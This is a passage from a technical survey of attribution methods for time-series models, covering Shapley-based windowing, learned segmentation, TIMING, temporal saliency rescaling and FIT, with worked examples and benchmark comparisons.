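| A block of three and a block of two | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1/3 for three samples, 0 for two |
| Two blocks of two and a single sample | 0 each | 1/3 each | 1/6 for four samples, 1/3 for one |

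Treating the run as one block of five gives the clearest result, because both methods attribute the output to the run as a whole. Cutting the run into three and two gives all the credit to the larger block, although the detector treats all five samples alike. Cutting it into two pairs and a single sample makes the three units interchangeable, because any two of them contain at least three high samples. The units therefore get equal credit, and the single sample gets twice as much as each sample in a pair.

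As with the two abnormal beats earlier, the Shapley values do not identify the detector's rule, because a detector that required all five samples would also give each of them 1/5.

### The cost of scoring single points

Single-sample Shapley values work well here, but they are practical only for short series, because $T$ time steps have $2^T$ subsets, or *coalitions*. One ECG lead with 5,000 readings has $2^{5000}$ coalitions, a number with 1,506 digits. Grouping those readings into ten windows of 500 reduces the count to $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

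The count grows even faster with several channels. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues) gives the number of terms in one reading's Shapley value as $2^{D \times T - 1}$ for $D$ channels and $T$ time steps. Its largest example has 62 clinical variables over 120 hours, or 7,440 readings. Merging each variable's readings into ten-hour windows leaves 744 units, still far too many for an exact calculation, so WindowSHAP uses KernelSHAP to sample coalitions. Merging cut processor time by 80%.

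Grouping reduces computation only if it happens before the scores are calculated. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining models that detect anomalies in industrial equipment, groups all the readings from each sensor or actuator in advance. It therefore calculates 44 values however long the series is, and its running time stayed almost constant as the series grew. Ordinary SHAP, with the scores added up afterwards, soon exceeded the one-second limit for real-time use.

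Grouping samples before computing Shapley values can also change the attributions. In the last row of the table, adding up single-sample values would give each of the two pairs 2/5 and the lone sample 1/5, whereas grouping first gives each of the three units 1/3.

### Fixed windows

Stationary WindowSHAP, the simplest version of the method, cuts the series into windows of equal length. It scores them with KernelSHAP, which fills absent windows with background data, then divides each window's score equally among its readings. The window boundaries don't depend on where a heartbeat begins and ends, whereas GRAIL's regions follow the waves that cardiologists recognise.

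Suppose the detector's five high samples are samples 14 to 18 in a longer series, and the windows cover samples 11–15, 16–20 and so on. The 16–20 window contains three of the high samples and gets all the credit. Samples 14 and 15 get none, and samples 19 and 20, which the detector never reads, get as much as samples 16 to 18.

Overlapping windows soften this error. Sliding WindowSHAP moves a window along the series and, at each position, divides every channel into the part inside the window and the part outside. *TSHAP*, a method for single-channel series by Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), does the same but calculates the Shapley value exactly, which is easy with only two units:

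$$\phi(w) = \tfrac12\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus w)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x'_{+w}) - f(x')\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the replacement series and $x'_{+w}$ is the same series with window $w$ of the real one pasted in. A reading's score is the average over all the windows that contain it, after dividing each window's score by its length. For the detector, the three approaches give:

| Sample | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
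|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed windows of five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sliding windows of five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The sliding map covers all five samples and is centred on the right one, but almost a quarter of its credit goes to samples the detector does not use. It also wrongly suggests that the middle sample matters most. Le Nguyen and Ifrim acknowledge that TSHAP can spread credit to irrelevant neighbours. They address this with a second version, TSHAP ROI (regions of interest), which joins consecutive high-scoring windows into one region and rescores it.

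Dynamic WindowSHAP adapts the window lengths to the prediction. It starts with the whole series as one window and halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold, until none does or it reaches a maximum number of windows. In a series of 32 samples with the same five high ones, the first cut leaves three of them in window 1–16, which scores 1, and two in window 17–32, which scores 0. After three more cuts, samples 13–14 and 15–16 are in separate windows, and the score of window 17–32 rises to 1/3 although that window has not changed. If the method had reached its maximum number of windows before the last of these cuts, samples 17 and 18 would have received no credit.

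A window can also score low because the evidence inside it cancels out. If one half raises the output by 0.4 and the other half lowers it by 0.4, the window scores zero and Dynamic WindowSHAP never splits it. Nayebi and colleagues regard such cancellation as a sign that the window is truly insignificant. That is reasonable when the scores of adjacent readings are noise, but not when two real events move the output in opposite directions.

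### Letting the data place the boundaries

Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, object that fixed windows can split an important pattern, or be too long or too short for it. Their method adapts LIME to forecasts, replacing whole segments with uninformative values. Besides uniform windows, it offers several ways to place the boundaries:

- **Exponential windows** grow longer towards the end of the series.
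- **Slope segmentation** uses the *matrix profile*, which records how far each short stretch is from its closest match elsewhere in the series. Boundaries go where this distance changes most sharply, since a repeated pattern may be giving way to something unusual.
- **Bin segmentation** joins neighbouring stretches whose distances to their closest matches are similar.
- **SAX segmentation** divides the range of values into levels and starts a new segment whenever the series moves to another level.

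Uniform windows worked well on inputs of 24 time steps, while slope segmentation did better on inputs of 72. Schlegel and colleagues call these results preliminary and still recommend uniform windows as a starting point.

Sivill and Flach (2022) also adapt LIME in *LIMESegment*, but for classification, and ask what a meaningful representation of a time series would be. Their segmentation algorithm finds each short window's closest match within the series and places a boundary between adjacent windows whose matches differ. LIMESegment removes a segment by replacing it with a background signal based on the series' underlying frequency. LEFTIST, a 2019 adaptation of LIME, uses equal-length segments and replaces them with a constant, an interpolated line or data from other series.

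Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared several of these methods on synthetic series containing two bursts of sine waves. They explained a hand-written rule that counts the cycles in each burst, rather than a trained network, so they knew which time steps it used. They scored each map on precision, the share of highlighted steps that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant steps that were highlighted, counting a step as correct only if its sign was also right. They also tested the methods on classifiers for five real datasets, measuring how much the output changed when they set the highest-scored readings to zero.

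| Method | Precision, synthetic | Recall, synthetic | Average score, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 0.486 | 0.975 | 0.213 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.183 |
| WindowSHAP, Stationary | 0.614 | 0.946 | 0.153 |
| WindowSHAP, Sliding | 0.542 | 0.975 | 0.194 |
| WindowSHAP, Dynamic | 0.534 | 0.694 | 0.176 |
| LIMESegment | 0.144 | 0.378 | 0.196 |
| LEFTIST | 0.325 | 0.838 | 0.110 |
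| Random scores | 0.191 | 0.496 | 0.027 |

LIMESegment did worse than random scores on the synthetic data but came second on the real data. The synthetic test has a known answer, but it covers only one kind of pattern and 30 test series. The real-data test replaces values with zeros, even though Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that 42 of 49 classifiers gave an all-zero series a confident label. Neither test isolates the effect of segment boundaries, because the methods also differ in how they remove segments and calculate scores.

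Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, come closer to isolating the effect of boundary placement. They used the same Shapley estimator with eight ways of placing segment boundaries, on five datasets and four classifiers. Equal-length segments usually did as well as the others or better, and they take almost no computation to place. They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the placement method, but their reported results compare placement methods and replacement values, not different numbers of segments.

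They suggest that equal-length segments did well partly because the other methods produced very similar segmentations. However, they measured similarity by how even the segment lengths were, which does not capture where the boundaries fall. Shifting every boundary by half a segment would leave the lengths almost unchanged but could cut a pattern in two.

Uneven segments also cause a problem when a method converts segment scores into scores for individual readings. Suppose a segment of 100 readings scores 0.5 and a segment of 5 readings scores 0.4. Copying each segment's score to all its readings ranks the long segment's readings first, but their scores then add up to 50 instead of 0.5. Dividing each score by the segment's length gives 0.005 and 0.08 per reading, which preserves the segment totals and ranks the short segment's readings first. Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing improved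 most results, especially for uneven segments. WindowSHAP had already divided its scores in the same way, although they present the technique as new.

Equal windows are therefore a reasonable default if the map stays roughly the same when the boundaries move. In the detector example, starting the windows two samples later moves the credit from samples 16–20 to samples 13–17. A change that large suggests that the map reflects the boundaries as well as the model.

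### Learning the shapes

Another approach is to look for segments that resemble known patterns. A *shapelet* is a short pattern that helps tell classes apart, such as the sharp central spike of a heartbeat. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to learn a small set of shapelets, then uses them to divide each series.

ShapeX slides every shapelet along the series and measures how well it matches at each time step. The steps where a shapelet's match exceeds a threshold become a segment, and each segment gets a Shapley value from the original classifier. To save time, ShapeX considers only coalitions of segments that are connected to the one it is scoring. It removes a segment running from step $a$ to step $b$ by drawing a straight line between its ends:

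$$x'_t = x_a + \frac{t-a}{b-a}(x_b - x_a)$$

Replacing a segment with a straight line between its ends avoids sudden jumps, but the result depends on exactly where the segment starts and ends. Suppose ShapeX finds a segment that covers exactly the detector's five high samples. Both ends are above the threshold, so the whole line is too, and the replacement changes nothing. If the segment extends one sample further on each side, the line runs between two low values and the segment gets full credit. Replacing a steady rise also changes nothing, because the rise is already a straight line.

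A more serious concern is that ShapeX trains its shapelets to predict the true labels, not the classifier's output, so they represent patterns that are useful in the data. For the earlier ECG classifier that relies on a machine's hum, ShapeX may propose no segment for the hum, which then cannot receive credit. Huang and colleagues call their explanations causal because removing a segment intervenes on the classifier's input. That is true of the segments ShapeX tests, as it is of occlusion, but ShapeX cannot measure the effect of a segment it never proposes.

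On ECGs, Huang and colleagues compared the maps with annotations of the clinically important QRS complexes. Their main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high when a map ranks the annotated readings above the rest. ShapeX scored 0.723, and 0.698 when it used the shapelet matches directly as scores, without grouping them into segments. The measure of recall fell much more, from 0.696 to 0.385, so grouping mainly helped the map cover whole complexes. Because the annotations show what clinicians consider important, these results are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

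ShapeX also did better on two real datasets than versions of itself that used equal-length segments. This differs from what Papadeas and colleagues found, but they did not test learned shapelets. Huang and colleagues measured how well the classifier predicted the true labels after they removed the lowest-scored readings, a test that favours segments trained on those labels.

Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, start from the observation that the same shape can mean different things in different recordings. A spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise and alarming at rest. CoLaX therefore adds a second learned network that summarises the whole series and adjusts how strongly each shape $k$ matches at time $t$:

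$$A'_{t,k} = w_k\, A_{t,k}\,(1 + \lambda c_t)$$

Here $A_{t,k}$ is the original match, $w_k$ is the weight of shape $k$ for this series, $c_t$ measures how strongly the surroundings at time $t$ match a learned type of context, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of $c_t$. Time steps where the adjusted match exceeds a threshold form the segments. CoLaX then removes segments by interpolation and calculates their Shapley values from the original classifier, much as ShapeX does. Its final map keeps only the size of each score, so it does not show whether a segment is evidence for or against the class.

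On four synthetic datasets, CoLaX improved the area under the precision–recall curve by an average of 30% over the best competing method. Replacing its series-specific weights with a fixed set lowered the average area from 0.888 to 0.637. On ECGs, CoLaX's area was only slightly larger than ShapeX's (0.741 vs. 0.723), and ShapeX did better on separate measures of precision (0.840 vs. 0.765) and recall (0.696 vs. 0.674).

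The improvement on the synthetic datasets may come partly from detecting inconspicuous patterns, not only from using context. Zhang and colleagues say the two hardest datasets place identical patterns in different contexts, and Huang and colleagues, who used the same datasets, say the pattern is no taller than the background. Randomising the local shapes lowered the precision–recall area by only 14% on average, while removing the context network lowered it by 49%, so the learned shapes may matter less than the design suggests. Like ShapeX, CoLaX trains its segment-finding networks on labels and can miss a pattern that only the classifier uses.

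### TIMING: keeping some segments intact

Segments can also improve a method that still scores every reading. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) uses them to change the path that integrated gradients follows. With a replacement value of zero, every point on the usual path is $\alpha x$, where $x$ is the original series and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1.

This scaling preserves the ratios between readings. If the second heartbeat in an ECG is twice as tall as the first, it stays twice as tall until both vanish. The method therefore never measures gradients with only one beat shrunk, which matters if the classifier compares the two. Scaling also takes the series outside the training distribution, since a training set of normal recordings probably contains no ECG at a tenth of its usual height.

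TIMING scales only part of the series. Let $M$ be a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as $x$, where 1 marks a reading to scale and 0 marks one to keep. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the score for one such mask is

$$\text{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d}\, M_{t,d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1-M) \odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

A reading's final score is the average over random masks that scale it:

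$$\text{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\text{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M) \,\big|\, M_{t,d} = 1\big]$$

Running integrated gradients separately for every mask would be slow. Jang and colleagues show that, if the gradients are bounded, averaging over masks can take place inside the integral. One path is then enough, with a new mask at each point:

1. Multiply the whole series by the current value of $\alpha$.
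2. Choose $n$ random segments, each in one channel and with a random start and length, and restore them to their original values.
3. Calculate the gradient for every reading and discard it for the restored ones.
4. Move to the next value of $\alpha$ and choose new segments.
5. Average each reading's gradients over the points where it was scaled, and multiply by the reading.

The partly restored series stay closer to the original, but they may still be unrealistic. When a full-height stretch sits next to one scaled to a tenth of its original height, the series jumps at the boundary, and a classifier sensitive to sharp edges may respond to that jump.

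TIMING keeps two of the formal properties, or *axioms*, of integrated gradients. *Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the replacement differ in only one reading and give different outputs, that reading gets a nonzero score. TIMING satisfies this because every mask that scales the reading leads to the ordinary integrated-gradients calculation. *Implementation invariance* requires that two models that give the same output for every input get the same map. This holds because TIMING depends only on the gradients of the output.

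TIMING loses *completeness*, the property that the scores add up to the change in output. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$, with both readings at 1 and a replacement value of zero. Ordinary integrated gradients gives each reading 1/2. If $x_2$ stays at 1 while $x_1$ shrinks, $x_1$ scores 1. If the masks hold the other reading at 1 half the time, each reading averages 3/4, so the scores total 1.5 although the output changed by only 1. TIMING scores are therefore better for ranking readings than for dividing up a prediction.

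To find out whether segments help, Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with a version that keeps individual readings at random. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from 32 variables over 48 hours. The score adds up the changes in its prediction as the test replaces the 50 highest-ranked readings with zeros one at a time, so higher is better. The average share of readings kept follows from the settings:

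| What stays at full value | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary integrated gradients) | 0% | 0.342 |
| Individual readings | 30% | 0.354 |
| Individual readings | 50% | 0.353 |
| Individual readings | 70% | 0.350 |
| 50 segments of 10 hours | about 27% | 0.355 |
| 100 segments of 10 hours | about 46% | 0.358 |
| 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours (default) | about 59% | 0.366 |

Most of the default's lead over individual readings came from allowing segments of up to 48 hours, which can keep a variable's entire record. Ten-hour segments scored only 0.001 to 0.005 more than individual readings when the share kept was similar. Jang and colleagues conclude that the default's lead shows the value of preserving temporal structure, but the standard errors are about 0.021, larger than any of these differences between segments and individual readings. With averages as replacements,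 the gap was smaller still. TIMING scored 0.177, individual readings 0.175 at best, and ordinary integrated gradients 0.172. The ablation gives some support to keeping long stretches of a channel intact, but little to the idea that short local patterns are what matter.

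## Separating important moments from important channels

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady et al., 2020) showed that methods developed for images often find the right moment in a multivariate series but attribute the prediction to the wrong channels.

### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues built 70 synthetic datasets, each with 50 time steps and 50 channels, by combining seven random processes for the background with ten layouts for the evidence. The processes ranged from Gaussian noise to noisy sine waves. In most layouts, the evidence is a block of readings shifted by +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The Middle Box layout puts this block in the centre of the grid of time steps and channels, and Moving Box changes its position from sample to sample. Other layouts confine the evidence to a few time steps or a few channels,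 or place the block in a different position for each class.

They trained two recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis; and a Transformer, which uses attention to combine information from all the steps. They compared ten attribution methods against random scores and reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

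To test an attribution map, the researchers removed the highest-scored readings and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. They knew the process that generated each dataset, so they could replace the removed readings with new draws from its distribution instead of zeros. This avoids most artificial values, although the training data never contain a half-erased block.

They also calculated each map's precision and recall against the planted block, weighting every reading by its score. This makes recall lenient because a planted reading with a score of zero does not count as missed. A map that highlights one planted reading and gives the other 874 a score of zero has perfect recall.

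### Right moment, wrong channel

The methods often identified the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every channel at those steps. When Ismail and colleagues assessed channels separately from time steps, they found very high recall and very low precision.

The figures they highlight are for the TCN, with precision and recall averaged over the different amounts removed. Deep SHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

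| Method | Middle Box, precision | Middle Box, recall | Moving Box, precision | Moving Box, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |

According to the paper, the block fills more than 35% of the table in both layouts, so random scores would have a precision of about 0.35. None of the three methods clearly beats that.

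The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method. On the same data, an image-style convolutional network (CNN) gave much clearer maps than the TCN. The number of channels also mattered. When Ismail and colleagues used images of handwritten digits as input to the TCN, the maps were readable with a single channel of 784 steps but harder to interpret with two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps.

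Ismail and colleagues conclude that attribution fails when time and channels are mixed, but they say the exact mechanism is still unknown. One plausible cause is that a TCN's first layer combines all the channels at each step, whereas an image-style CNN starts with small patches of neighbouring channels and steps. These patches suit the planted blocks, whose channels are adjacent. The CNN's advantage may not hold for real data, where the order of the channels is often arbitrary. Ismail and colleagues also warn against treating time series as images, since this can make the model less accurate.

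### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Their remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), scores time steps first and channels second. It works on top of any attribution method, and a small example shows how. Suppose a model reads channels $A$ and $B$ over two time steps and computes

$$f = A_2^2 + 2B_2$$

with $A_2 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0.1$. Of the output of 1.2, $A_2$ contributes 1 and $B_2$ contributes 0.2. The slopes are $2A_2 = 2$ for $A_2$ and 2 for $B_2$, so gradient saliency finds the right time step but scores both channels equally. TSR then proceeds as follows:

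1. **Time relevance.** Set all the channels at one time step to zero, recompute the map and add up the absolute changes in its scores. At step 2, the slopes go from 2 and 2 to 0 and 2, so the time relevance is 2. At step 1 it is 0.
2. **Threshold.** Keep only the time steps whose relevance exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, only step 2 remains.
3. **Channel relevance.** At each remaining step, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map again. This gives 2 for $A_2$ and 0 for $B_2$.
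4. **Product.** Multiply the two relevances. $A_2$ gets $2 \times 2 = 4$ and $B_2$ gets $2 \times 0 = 0$.

TSR now ranks the channels correctly, but it scores $B_2$ zero because it measures changes in the map rather than in the output, and the slope of a linear term never changes. If the whole model were linear, TSR with plain gradients would score every reading zero.

The threshold can also miss a channel that matters a little at every step, because that channel may never make any single step relevant enough to keep.

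With $T$ time steps and $D$ channels, TSR needs $T$ extra maps for the time steps and up to $T \times D$ for the channels. For a 50-by-50 table, this comes to $50 + 2500 = 2550$ extra maps to explain one prediction. A threshold that keeps 45% of the steps reduces the total to 1,175.

Ismail and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, which masks each time step once and each channel once, for a total of 100 maps. But it can assign relevance to the wrong combinations of step and channel. If a model uses channel $A$ only at step 1 and channel $B$ only at step 2, and both matter equally, the two steps get equal relevance, and so do the two channels. Multiplying step relevance by channel relevance gives all four readings the same score, although the model doesn't use two of them.

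On the TCN, adding TSR to gradient saliency raised precision from 0.328 to 0.381 on Middle Box and from 0.229 to 0.326 on Moving Box. Recall rose from 0.457 to 0.471 on Middle Box and from 0.394 to 0.456 on Moving Box. Even with TSR, most of the highlighted score fell outside the planted block. TSR did not improve the maps from SmoothGrad, perhaps because the noise SmoothGrad adds makes changes between maps less reliable.

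### WinTSR

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) adapts TSR to forecasting and to models that read a fixed window of past values. Its main change is to measure how much the model's output changes, rather than how much another method's map changes. In the example, masking $A_2$ changes the output by 1 and masking $B_2$ changes it by 0.2. If the time scores are divided by the largest one, step 2 has a time score of 1, so the final scores are 1 and 0.2, which match the actual contributions.

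WinTSR is faster because each test takes one run of the model instead of a new map. A window of 96 hours with five channels needs $96 + 480 = 576$ masked runs.

WinTSR multiplies feature ablation (occlusion of single readings) by a time score. All channels at a given step share the same time score, so the multiplication can improve comparisons between steps, but WinTSR still ranks the channels within a step as feature ablation does. The multiplication also exaggerates differences between steps. If two steps each have one active channel, and one channel moves the output twice as far as the other, its final score is four times as large.

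Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on five models. They masked the highest-scored readings, which should change the output a lot, and then masked all the others, which should change it little. TSR, run on top of integrated gradients, was too slow for one of the models. The averages over the other four are:

| Method | Electricity, top readings masked (higher is better) | Electricity, others masked (lower is better) | Traffic, top readings masked (higher is better) | Traffic, others masked (lower is better) |
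|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Feature ablation | 11.1 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 19.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.1 | 18.8 | 11.1 | 22.1 |
| TSR | 8.9 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 17.4 |

WinTSR beats feature ablation in every column, which suggests that the time score helps. However, this is little evidence that WinTSR finds the right channels, because the forecasting datasets have only five inputs, some of which encode the time, and no planted channel to check against.

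### Later evidence on the original failure

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, criticise the 2020 benchmark because a constant shift does not require a network to learn how values depend on one another over time, and because the network may not use the whole planted block. They designed a synthetic dataset in which the network must combine at least two channels and learn time dependencies. They also corrupted random parts of the training series so that the networks would get used to missing readings.

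Their results were more encouraging. They ranked readings by attribution score, removed the top ones and measured how far the model's score for the class fell. On a scale where higher is better, sampled Shapley values scored 0.943 for a Transformer, compared with 0.407 for a random ranking. For a recurrent network, the scores were 0.554 and 0.302. Every method except KernelSHAP clearly beat random ranking on all the networks. The test does not separate errors about time from errors about channels, so these results do not refute the 2020 finding.

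In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) took five real single-channel datasets, placed each series beside channels of random noise, and trained networks to classify the result. The saliency methods found the important time steps but struggled to pick out the real channel for the TCN and the Transformer. The paper supports this with maps of one example, so the evidence is suggestive rather than precise.

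They also moved the real series earlier or later within the padded input and checked whether its readings kept the same importance ranking. On one electricity dataset, the average rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.85 with a recurrent network, 0.06 with the TCN and 0.03 with the Transformer. Part of this instability may come from the networks themselves, which might process the same pattern differently depending on its position.

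Some recent work objects to scoring readings individually. *EXCODER* (2026) argues that TSR may obscure dependencies between consecutive readings because it combines scores at individual time points. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) finds that separate maps for successive predictions do not retain contributions from earlier steps. These objections concern what a map can represent, so they would apply even if TSR always found the right channel.

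### Evidence shared between channels

Bundle branch blocks show why the channel matters. Right and left blocks both widen the QRS complex, so the evidence for each appears in the same part of the heartbeat. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) lists how they differ across leads. A right block produces an M-shaped complex in V1 and V2 and a broad, slurred S wave in V5 and V6. A left block produces a broad, notched R wave in V5 and V6. An attribution map that shows the correct moment but not the lead cannot distinguish the two conditions.

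An attribution method can find the right moment by coincidence. Gumpfer and colleagues compared the scores from 13 gradient-based methods with the parts of the heartbeat that clinical guidelines identify as important. For right bundle branch block, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation put 97.0% of its positive score in the relevant part, the QRS complex. For reduced blood flow to the heart, where the evidence lies in the low, flat ST segment, it put only 4.6% there. Its scores mostly followed the height of the signal, which is greatest in the QRS complex.

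This tests only whether the timing is plausible, so a map that highlights the QRS complex in an uninformative lead gets full credit. Even a map that highlights a lead doctors use may be wrong about a particular model, because the model may not rely on that lead. When Turbé and colleagues explained a classifier for right bundle branch block, the Shapley values indicated that it relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors also use others.

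WinTSR can also miss evidence that appears in two leads. Suppose a classifier detects a right block when either the M shape in V1 or the slurred S wave in V6 is present, and a recording contains both at the same moment. Masking that moment in every lead removes the detection, so WinTSR gives it a high time score. But masking either lead alone changes nothing, as with the two abnormal beats earlier, so both channel scores are zero, and so are their products with the time score.

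A map also cannot show which readings the model combines, whether at the same time step or different ones. Suppose $f = A_1 B_2$, with both readings at 1. The effect of $A_1$ depends on the value of $B$ one step later, but a map has cells only for individual readings. A 50-by-50 table has 2,500 readings and more than 3.1 million pairs of readings.

TSR comes close to finding this connection. Masking $A_1$ lowers the slope for $B_2$ from 1 to 0, which reveals that the two readings interact. But TSR sums the changes across the map, so the final score does not show which other reading was involved.

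*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* uses two successive readings to illustrate the ambiguity between direct and indirect influence. The same ambiguity arises between channels when one tends to drive another a few steps later.

### PAX-TS and the limits of testing one channel at a time

Forecasting explanations can keep more of this information by recording which output each input affects. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) slightly raises or lowers the readings around one time step in one channel, then measures how much each forecast value changes per unit of change in the input. Averaging the sizes of these effects over time gives a $D \times D$ table of how strongly each input channel affects each forecast channel. For any pair of channels, a second table shows which past steps affect which future ones, which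 reveals lagged effects between channels.

Kreuzer and colleagues use the example of iTransformer, a Transformer that forecasts seven channels of electricity data. Channel 5 strongly affected the forecasts for channels 0 and 2, more than those channels' own past values did. With 20 input steps, seven channels and six sizes of change, such an analysis requires 840 runs with altered inputs. They report that it generally took less than a minute per dataset.

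PAX-TS calls these effects cross-channel correlations, but they measure the model's response, which is what matters for faithfulness. PAX-TS changes readings by at most 10%, so it can miss effects that appear only with larger changes. Each change is also proportional to the reading, so a reading of zero never changes. Most importantly, PAX-TS alters one channel at a time, so it cannot detect evidence that several channels share.

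*Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it replaces one channel at a time. The researchers replaced a channel's whole history with its history from another time and measured the increase in forecast error. On a dataset with 321 channels of electricity use, replacing every channel except the one being forecast raised iTransformer's error at the end of the forecast by 53.3%. Replacing one channel at a time raised it by an average of 0.029%. If all 320 other channels had that average effect, the increases would add up to only about 9%.

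The other channels therefore matter as a group, although hardly any seems to matter alone. Redundancy is a likely reason, because the model can often recover one channel's information from the others. Redundancy could explain why a map misses channels that the model uses, but not why the maps in the 2020 benchmark highlighted channels that contained only noise.

Choi and colleagues also separate three questions about a channel's importance: whether it is related to the target, whether it helps to predict the target, and whether a trained model uses it. The answers differed. Across eight test conditions, the median rank correlation between how strongly channels correlated with the target and how much iTransformer relied on them was only 0.02.

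Different models also relied on different channels. On three datasets, the median rank correlations between iTransformer and two other forecasters, TimesNet and TimeMixer, were all between −0.09 and 0.10. Random variation in the test probably does not explain this, at least for TimeMixer, whose rankings stayed much the same when the replacement histories changed. One forecaster's important channels are therefore poor evidence of which channels another uses, even when both were trained on the same data.

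## Accounting for order and delayed effects

When a model predicts at every time step, as a bedside monitor does, explaining one prediction means finding which past reading changed the patient's predicted risk and when the change occurred, since a reading can take effect some time after it arrives. The explanation also must not use values from later in the recording, because the model did not have them when it made the prediction.

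Later values can enter an explanation even if the model never uses them. Blurring replaces a reading with an average of its neighbours on both sides, and a channel mean taken over the whole recording includes readings from hours later. A sliding window that extends past the current step spreads its score over past and future readings. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* reports scores on future readings in maps from occlusion, feature ablation and permutation, although the model being explained masks everything after the current step. These scores cannot describe that model, because changing a future reading would not change its prediction.

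### FIT and the shift in the prediction

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT (Feature Importance in Time) for models that predict at every step. FIT explains how the prediction has changed since the previous step. It measures the change by KL divergence, which for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible outcomes $y$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

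This is zero when the distributions are equal, and large when $Q$ gives a low probability to an outcome that is likely under $P$.

Let $X_{1:t}$ be all the readings up to step $t$, and $x_{S,t}$ the readings at step $t$ in a set of channels $S$, usually just one. The score is

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

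The first term is the whole shift in the model's prediction since the previous step. The second is the part left unexplained when only the new readings in $S$ are known. FIT calculates the second term by using a learned generator to draw the other channels' new readings, given the past and $x_{S,t}$, and averaging the model's output over the draws. FIT therefore keeps the readings it is scoring and removes the others, the reverse of occlusion. A score can be negative if knowing only the new readings in $S$ makes the prediction worse than knowing no new readings.

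Suppose a model monitors channels $A$ and $B$. It gives a risk of 0.1 until $A$ spikes and 0.9 from then on, and it ignores $B$. Spikes are so rare that the generator never draws one. At the spike, the shift is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$$

If only $A$ is known, the risk is 0.9 and none of the shift remains unexplained, so $A$ correctly scores 1.76. If only $B$ is known, the risk stays at 0.1 and the whole shift remains unexplained, so $B$ correctly scores 0.

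Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on three synthetic datasets. In the Spike data, which resemble this example, the label changes to 1 at the first spike in one of three channels. FIT's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.866, below the 0.932 of augmented occlusion, which replaces a reading with a draw from the data. In the State data, a hidden process switches between two states, and the label depends on a different channel in each. FIT scored 0.171, and the next best method scored 0.041. On the Switch-Feature data, a harder version of the State data, FIT scored 0.159 and the next best method scored 0.048.

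The ground-truth attributions for the State data favour FIT because they mark the relevant channel only when the state changes, even though the label at every step depends on that channel's current reading. Tonekaboni and colleagues fault gradient methods for continuing to highlight the channel throughout the state, but a faithful explanation of why the risk is high, rather than why it has changed, would also highlight it throughout.

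They also explained two models trained on MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. They replaced each patient's 50 highest-scored readings with earlier values carried forward, then measured the drop in AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For predicting death, replacing the readings that FIT scored highest lowered AUROC by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for ordinary occlusion. However, this test used only patients whose risk had changed sharply, which suits a method that explains changes. For predicting treatments such as ventilation, the drop was 0.050 for FIT, compared with 0.072 for a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

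### A delayed effect

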